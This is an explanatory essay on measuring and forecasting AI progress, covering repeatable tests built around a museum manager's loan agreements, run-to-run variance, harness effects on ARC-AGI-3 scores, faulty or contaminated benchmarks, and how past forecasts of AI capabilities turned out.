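A sceptic who has to change his mind makes a better news story than a chatbot whose score goes from 0 to 4 out of 90. On 6 April 2023, the day after Landsburg reported GPT-4's score of 4, the Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) described Caplan as sceptical until AI aced his exam.

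This can badly distort a reader's idea of how often verdicts fail. Suppose 100 people repeat a test after a year, and the result reverses for 30 of them. If half of those 30 write about it, and only a tenth of the other 70 do, a reader will find 15 reversals among 22 reports and think that 68% of verdicts failed, when the true figure is 30%. The cases here can't supply the true figure either, because someone chose to publish each of them. To estimate it, someone would have to take a list of old verdicts, repeat the test behind each one, and include every result.

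People also choose which tests to repeat, and they mostly choose failures. Caplan, Landsburg, Alexander and Twilight Patriot all began with something AI did badly. If a model fails partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better the next time even if it hasn't changed. Caplan recorded only one answer per question from each model, so luck may have affected his scores, though hardly enough to explain a rise of 42 points.

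Successful tests need repeating just as much as failed ones. A replacement model may be worse at a particular job than the one before it, as some of the Civil War photo researchers found with their newer face-recognition software. Someone who was impressed once and never tries the same task again can't notice such a decline.

### "Try the newest model"

Landsburg's readers were right that he could learn nothing about GPT-4 from his first test. But after GPT-4 failed too, someone could have told him to wait for the next model. People can give this advice after any failure, and no result can prove it wrong, because another model is always on the way.

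It is still good advice for someone choosing a tool who last tried one a year ago. But it can be proved false only if the person giving it names the model, the task, the pass mark and the date before anyone runs the test. Alexander and Vitor did this, although in 2022 they couldn't know which model would be best in 2025, so they agreed on a rule for choosing it, which works just as well. If GPT-4o had failed on 1 June 2025, Alexander would have owed $100, no matter what OpenAI was about to release in July. His readers could also use these terms to reject his early claim of victory.

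Sceptics can protect their position in a similar way, by choosing a harder test whenever AI passes the old one. Twilight Patriot followed his Super Bowl result with two new tests that AI still failed. A harder test is fair and can be informative, as Alexander's fox shows. But it tests a new claim, and the sceptic should first admit that he was wrong about the old one. Caplan did so in the subtitle of his second post: "When the answers change, I change my mind."

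Suppose a colleague tells the museum manager that the newest model would have no trouble with her loan agreements. She can ask him to write down exactly what he means. He might write that by 1 February GPT-6.2 Sol, on the paid plan, will summarise 20 agreements from the museum's files and get every return date and insurance value right in at least 19. If it manages only 16, his claim was wrong. He can make a new claim about a later model, but she has no reason to pay for a subscription in the meantime. She should also agree before the test that if the model gets at least 19 right, she will let it write the first drafts without adding a harder test, such as another 20 agreements in Welsh.

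## Building a test that can be repeated

If GPT-6.2 Sol gets at least 19 of the 20 loan agreements right, the museum manager's colleague was right about that model. By next summer the manager may be using a different model, and she will want to know whether it does the job better, worse or about as well. To compare results from different dates, she needs a fixed test set, which consists of tasks, instructions and scoring rules that she keeps unchanged.

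### Choose the tasks and write the answers first

The tasks should come from real work and be picked by a rule, such as every tenth loan agreement in the files, because the ones she remembers are probably unusual. Suppose she takes 30 agreements and asks the system for the return date, the insurance value and who pays for transport in each. Each set should contain only one kind of task, since in a mixed set an improvement on one kind can hide a decline on another.

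The test should include some tasks that today's systems fail. If the current system already passes 25 of the 30, a later one can gain at most five, and even five gains with no losses would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. She might replace a few routine agreements with harder ones, such as those with handwritten amendments. The total would then understate how well the system handles everyday agreements, so she should also count the routine ones separately.

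If a tester finds the hard tasks by trying them out, she shouldn't use those trials as her first score, because a system that failed some of them through bad luck will tend to do better next time even if it hasn't changed. She should finalize the list of tasks first, then run them all again to get the first score.

Next she writes the instructions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, prints the full instructions that each model receives. They list the tools it can use, cap the conversation at a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and explain that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns none. The manager's instructions may be a single paragraph, but she should save it and paste in the same text every time. Carlini, in *my benchmark for large language models*, deliberately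 asked plain questions without the elaborate prompting that researchers use to improve a model's answers. That would suit the manager too if her staff will type plain questions.

She also writes down the correct answers and the pass mark before she sees any output. A summary might pass only if it gets all three facts right, however well it reads.

Developers train models on text from the web, so she should keep the tasks and answers offline. If the product lets her opt out of having her conversations used for training, she should do so before the first run. Even a "private" test may be visible to a developer whose models it measures. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but anyone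 comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's should know about it.

### Run the tasks, mark the answers and keep them

Each time she runs the test, she should record exactly what she tested. The entries in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 December 2026 |
| Model and tier | GPT-6.2 Sol, paid plan |
| Harness | Chat window, with the agreement attached and web search off |
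| Settings | Default reasoning, memory off |
| Runs | Three per task, each in a new conversation |
| Cost | One month's subscription and five hours of staff time |
| Result | 12 of 30 tasks passed |

A tester needs several runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Somebody who tried each model once could have ranked either one higher.

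Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They tested three models in two harnesses at two settings, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A developer who announces a gain of two or three points after a single run may therefore just have been lucky.

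Chance affects scores more when the set of tasks is small. If the manager's tasks varied as much as theirs, chance alone would typically move a single-run score on 30 tasks by about 6 points, or two tasks. A lead can also depend on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, and one task alone contributed an advantage of 0.300.

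Most of the variation usually comes from some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on each of 32 test items. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The manager should note which tasks give mixed results, because staff can rely least on a single answer for those tasks.

She also has to decide beforehand how to combine the runs. One of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is relevant to a programmer who can run each attempt through a reliable set of tests and keep the one that passes. The manager can't tell which of five summaries is right without reading the agreement herself, so that figure would overstate how useful the system is to her. She might count a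 task as passed if at least two of three runs are right, or require all three if nobody will check the summaries.

More runs can't make up for having too few tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that on one coding task, researchers would need about 21 runs of each model to detect an upgrade, and 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell the agents apart. Even then, they would learn only about that task. The manager wants to know about loan agreements in general, so once she has three runs of each, she will probably learn more from ten more agreements than from ten more runs.

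A colleague should then mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them, because what people have heard about a model can influence their ratings. The manager can copy the answers into identically formatted documents, remove the product names and shuffle old and new answers together. Ethan Mollick's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, describes how OpenAI used blind marking for its GDPval test. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Grading took more than an hour per question, so most organisations will need shorter tasks.

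Finally, she should keep every answer, including the failures. Willison helped develop smevals, a small program for such tests that runs the tasks and grades the answers in separate steps, so users can regrade old answers after correcting a grading rule. She could do the same with a folder of saved answers.

### Keep the same harness or use the best one

By next summer the harness may have changed along with the model. The manager could put the new model in the old chat window, or use a newer agent that opens the museum's files itself. These two setups could give very different results, as two scores for GPT-6 Astra show.

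ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. On one day in September 2026, Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort.

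| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, so the harness is not the only difference between them. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses is 36 points for "max" and 45 for "high". The better results also cost less, which is one reason to record cost.

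The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with the features switched on. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also show a large difference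 in the same direction.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, so it is the better choice for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do now with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, mixed up the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, a gap of 92 points. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points.

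The manager should run the new model in the old harness first, and then in the best harness she can get. The first result shows the effect of changing only the model, and the second shows what the museum could have if it also changed its way of working. If she has time for only one test and is deciding what to buy, she should test the product as her staff would use it.

Keeping the harness fixed doesn't isolate the model completely, because a harness can suit one model better than another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a model upgrade helped one coding agent more than twice as much as the others, and the ranking of the agents reversed between models. So the manager should report that the new model did better in that chat window, and not assume the gain would be the same elsewhere.

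### Work out what the scores can show

The current system's 12 passes out of 30 give a success rate of 40%, but another 30 agreements would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the plausible range, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 – *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.4), *n* is the number of tasks (30), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range runs from about 25% to 58%, so the system might succeed on only a quarter of agreements like these or on more than half.

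Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests, or a Bayesian one based on the same model as the payroll clerk's estimates. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 – *p*)/*n*), would give almost the same answer here, 22% to 58%. But if a system failed all 30 tasks, that formula would give 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 11%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

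Suppose a later system passes 21 of the same 30 tasks. Its Wilson interval is 52% to 83%, which overlaps with the earlier system's, but the difference could still be real. Both systems did the same tasks, so the manager can compare them task by task.

| | New system passed | New system failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old system passed | 10 | 2 |
| Old system failed | 11 | 7 |

Seventeen tasks had the same result both times and tell her nothing about which system is better. Of the other 13, the new system gained 11 and lost two. If the systems were equally good, each of these 13 changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The chance of getting 11 or more heads in 13 tosses is 92 in 8,192. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives *p* = 0.02. (This *p* is a probability, not the success rate in the formula above.)

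She can therefore be fairly confident that the new system is better at these tasks, but the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 percentage points. She should also read the two answers that got worse, since a new kind of mistake about insurance values might matter more than several gains.

With only 10 tasks, she would probably have missed this improvement. A similar pattern would be about four gains and one loss, and five coin tosses split at least that unevenly 12 times in 32 (*p* = 0.38). From that result, she should conclude that she can't tell whether the system has improved, not that it hasn't. Even with no losses, she would need six gains to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

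If she ran each of the 10 tasks three times, she wouldn't have 30 independent results, because the system may misread a confusing clause in an agreement on every run. She should combine the three runs of each task into one verdict before using either calculation.

### Check whether the test is at fault

The calculations assume that the marking is correct, but even experts get it wrong. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older test, after having three engineers review each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

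In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", although the description never gave that name. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The manager's marking would be too narrow if she failed a summary for writing "20,000 GBP" instead of "£20,000". She would be requiring extra work if she deducted marks for leaving out the courier's name, which she hadn't asked for.

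These faults can make AI progress appear to slow. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest score a system could fairly earn would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen by only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which may be at least partly because there was little room left to improve.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set were broken too. Some of the tests were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Faulty grading can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is.

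Mathematics tests have had the same trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. Epoch AI gave it a new version number and kept the old version available, so readers can see which version a score belongs to.

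The manager may notice a mistake in her answer key when two different systems give the same "wrong" date, and she should then reread the agreement. She should also recheck some of the passes, because reviewing only the failures would miss answers she marked too generously. When she corrects the key, she can regrade all the saved outputs. If she has to rewrite a task, she should leave it out of comparisons with earlier systems, because their saved outputs answer the old version.

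Contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test, is harder to spot. One possible sign is output containing information that the task never mentions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning correctly identified the software version that had introduced that setting. OpenAI also probed other developers' models, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID number. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores.

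The manager could set aside ten spare agreements from the start and use them only if a new system's score looks suspiciously good. If the system passes nearly all of the original 30 but few of the spares, she should suspect contamination. Once she has used the spares, she will need new ones.

A test also stops being useful for comparing systems when nearly all of them pass, a problem called saturation. In the Standard harness, Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter they were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the test could barely distinguish between settings. The remedy is to add a separate set of harder tasks and keep running the old set to detect whether a later system gets worse.

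When every system fails a test, the manager can't tell whether any of them is getting closer to passing. The task may be too hard, or the answer key or the harness may be faulty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve every game in it, and later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the harness may have been part of the problem. The manager should ask an employee to do the task from the same documents and instructions. If the employee succeeds, the manager can score the three facts separately, because a system that now gets two of them right has improved even though it still fails the test.

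Markers can change too. A colleague may become stricter over the year, or a developer may update an AI model the manager uses as a marker. To check, she can slip ten old answers into each new batch. If their marks differ from last time, the standard has shifted, and the same marker should grade both the old and new sets of answers again in one sitting.

The system can also vary under the same name. Willison pointed to tests in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, performed differently depending on which company hosted it. The manager can keep a short list of tasks that a system has always passed and rerun them when staff report that it seems different. If several now fail under the same settings, she should start a new row in her records even if the supplier has announced nothing. Because she repeats the same tasks, she has a better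 chance of noticing a change than the users who tried to spot a new facial-recognition model from searches that started with different photographs.

### Pelicans, otters and job interviews

Many experienced users test new models with a favourite question. Since October 2024, Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. He meant it as a joke about how absurdly hard models are to compare, but for a long time the more useful ones also drew better pelicans.

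That link did not hold on 16 April 2026. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) preferred the drawing by a small Alibaba model on his laptop to one by Anthropic's newest model, which got the shape of the bicycle frame wrong. He very much doubted that the small model was more useful in general. To check whether Alibaba had trained it on pelicans, he used up one of his secret reserve prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and he again preferred the small model's drawing.

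One drawing of a flamingo can't show whether a model is unusually good at drawing pelicans on bicycles, so Castillo (2026) ran a controlled test in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles, gave each of the 48 prompts to seven models three times, and had another AI model rate the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations. After he adjusted for the difficulty of each combination, no developer's model drew pelicans on bicycles significantly better than its other drawings would predict.

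The experiment could have missed an advantage of up to about 0.6 points, and Castillo didn't check whether the AI marker would give the same drawing the same rating twice. One result fell below the usual threshold. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles unexpectedly well, with *p* = 0.022, almost exactly the manager's figure for her 30 agreements. But Castillo had made 21 comparisons and could expect about one to fall below the threshold by luck, so he rightly discounted the result. The manager's figure counts for more because it comes from a single planned comparison. It would count for much less if she tried six new systems and reported only the best.

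Mollick's equivalent of the pelican test is to ask for a picture of an otter on a plane, which image models now draw too easily for it to be much of a test. In the One Useful Thing post, he argues that such tests are enough for an individual who wants a feel for a model, but that an organisation should interview an AI system as carefully as it would a job applicant. The organisation would give the system realistic tasks from its own work, run them several times, and have experts mark the results.

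A repeatable test can also cover matters of judgement, where no answer key exists. Mollick asked several models, ten times each, to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely from those of other models. All the models rated the idea higher than Mollick, who would have given it 2 at most. A company that asks one model about hundreds of proposals could be pushed in the same direction every time, and a test with only right and wrong answers wouldn't reveal it.

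An informal test takes a minute and can reveal something that nobody thought to include in a fixed set. But the person running it usually sees only one answer, knows which model gave it, and decides afterwards what counts as good. The museum manager could ask every new model to write a label for the strangest object in the collection. If the label is much better or worse than she expected, she can test the model on the 30 agreements before she changes anything.

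## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The museum manager can use her 30 loan agreements to measure how AI has changed since her last test. If a supplier offers her a two-year contract, she also needs to estimate how AI will change before the contract ends. People have published forecasts of AI progress with numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to see which way the forecasters erred.

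### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

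| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters were wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are better evidence, but they don't count as four separate mistakes, because general improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them.

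Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts' better results on AI may therefore reflect some optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

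Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur, or quantities that move slowly. AI test scores changed quickly, so the rules' success doesn't mean the manager should assume AI won't change.

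An earlier series of forecasts suggests why people were so wrong. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, describes forecasts he commissioned in 2021 through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Participants expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. A single model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7% to 50% just before the deadline.

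Minerva also surprised the superforecasters in the tournament. In their first round of forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance that a MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. A system scored 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict Minerva, and that some may have run out of time to account for it. On MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters' median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%.

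Other people forecast the same scores well. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, came close on both tests in 2023, and so did Steinhardt, who judged himself about as accurate as Metaculus. He was assessing his own forecasts on only two results, but he had published them and his reasons a year before.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand a year later. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and posts on X. The group expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

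| Measure | Value shown at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert reference solution = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
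| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because two opposite errors offset each other. The median was about 30% too low before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high after it. OpenAI had measured o3's 24% score itself, and in Epoch AI's own tests o3's best score was closer to 18.7%. The final result came from Epoch AI's tests, so the change of tester may explain part of the later overestimate.

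The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is also uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and two other leading models might have done better, in which case the forecasts were too low.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 7 points too high. Some forecasters had argued that developers trained their models specifically for this kind of test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, citing estimates that 5–10% of the problems were faulty. If OpenAI's audit figure of about 16% is more accurate, the forecasters may have misjudged the quality of the test as well as the models' abilities.

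Forecasts of Cybench scores were 20 points too low. Few of the forecasters who explained their forecasts had extended the existing trend. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions attracts unwelcome attention. A forecast of a published score depends on what companies choose to report as well as on what their systems can do.

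Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. Participants were clearly too sure about revenue, but these percentages don't measure calibration directly, because everyone answering a question was predicting the same event, and one unusual year could make most of them wrong.

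Most of the forecasters expected AI to transform the world soon, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. OpenAI rated the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons as "medium", and the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating to "high", which it did. But they expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

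### The $4.7 billion starting point

The revenue forecast started from an out-of-date figure. AI Digest displayed $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, a total of about $6.4 billion.

Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the older figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the newer figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. A forecaster who tripled the newer figure would have been about $5 billion closer to the actual $30.4 billion, but still more than $11 billion too low.

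The median forecaster was a little bolder, predicting $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure shown on the screen. Applying the same multiple to the true starting level of $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose to nearly 4.8 times its true starting level in a single year.

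Relying on an outdated baseline is a different problem from anchoring. A person who triples an outdated figure may have reasoned well from the information she had. She would be anchoring if she had seen both the old and current figures, known which was current, and still made an estimate too close to the old one.

Forecasts that start from an outdated score can still be too high. AI Digest took several weeks to add o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, so some participants started from 55% instead of 71.7%. That should have pulled the forecasts down, but the median was still too high.

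### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantities it could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The grade depends on how the team averaged its results. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This choice made the forecast look worse, which is somewhat reassuring because the team was grading its own work.

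If the pace stayed at 65%, an event that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months. At that pace, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the rest of the scenario is sound, and results from 2025 can't establish that.

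The individual errors had different causes. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 66% of the pace shown in the team's original graph, but that graph contained an error. The length grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model.

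The team also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because its baseline was too high. It has since lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of that year is now about what it had originally assumed for the start. The revenue forecasters had made the opposite mistake, starting from a figure that was too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had overestimated progress on almost every test. FrontierMath was the exception, and she had submitted her forecast for it about a week before o3 raised the score from 2% to 24%.

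She predicted revenue of $17 billion, missing by as much as everyone else. At first she blamed a misreading. The question was about annualised revenue (December's income multiplied by 12), but she had thought it meant the total for the year, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the starting figure she was given, in which case the misreading didn't matter. Forecasters can find it hard to explain their errors even with their own answers in front of them.

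For December 2026 she predicts $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She describes the central figure as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. If she meant to assume faster growth after the previous year's miss, she raised her forecast by less than she intended.

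### Predictions that things would take longer

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, published predictions with dates on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Many readers thought them very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. He said, for instance, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early. This one would still count as correct if the taxis arrived in 2040 or never, even though anyone who expected them everywhere by 2029 would have planned badly. A long run of successes is therefore good evidence that other people promised things too early, but weaker evidence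 that Brooks knew when they would happen.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Rodney Brooks scored seven of his predictions before their dates had passed. His case for scoring the taxi prediction early is fairly strong. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He left 19 predictions open, including five for things he doesn't expect before 2050.

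Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what companies promised but aren't. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. The distinction is useful for estimating what a taxi service costs to run. It also gives a forecaster some room to decide afterwards what he meant, though Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction and let Waymo's cars count.

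He grades himself most generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success for that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are built with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so a stricter judge could mark the prediction wrong.

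Brooks separates the speed of research from the speed at which a technology spreads through the economy, and thinks that people confuse the two. His record is mainly about robots, vehicles and rockets, which companies have to build, insure and maintain, so the museum manager can learn little from it about whether next year's chatbot will read a handwritten amendment. In November he argued in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) that current machine-learning methods may reach their limits, as steam power did, but he said nobody knows when, so the claim can't be scored.

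In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as having come true. That count means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. His first prediction for 2026 was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would not arrive that year or the next, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. Someone who predicts every January that a rare event won't happen by December can build an excellent record while knowing little about the event, and the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament in the same way.

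Some predictions of slow progress have been badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that on a podcast, the forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1–2 years. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. Cowen's estimate looks much closer, even though Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author had doubted this a year earlier and now works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that recent tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict contests.

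### Forecasts that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that the vast majority of forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies did. The experts also disagreed a great deal, so "what experts think" can hide a wide range of views.

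In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the progress expected by the end of 2030 had apparently taken only weeks.

But the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. A reader pointed out that the previous leading models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. By the Wilson formula, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 15% and 58%. The experts' forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to show that progress came four years earlier than they expected.

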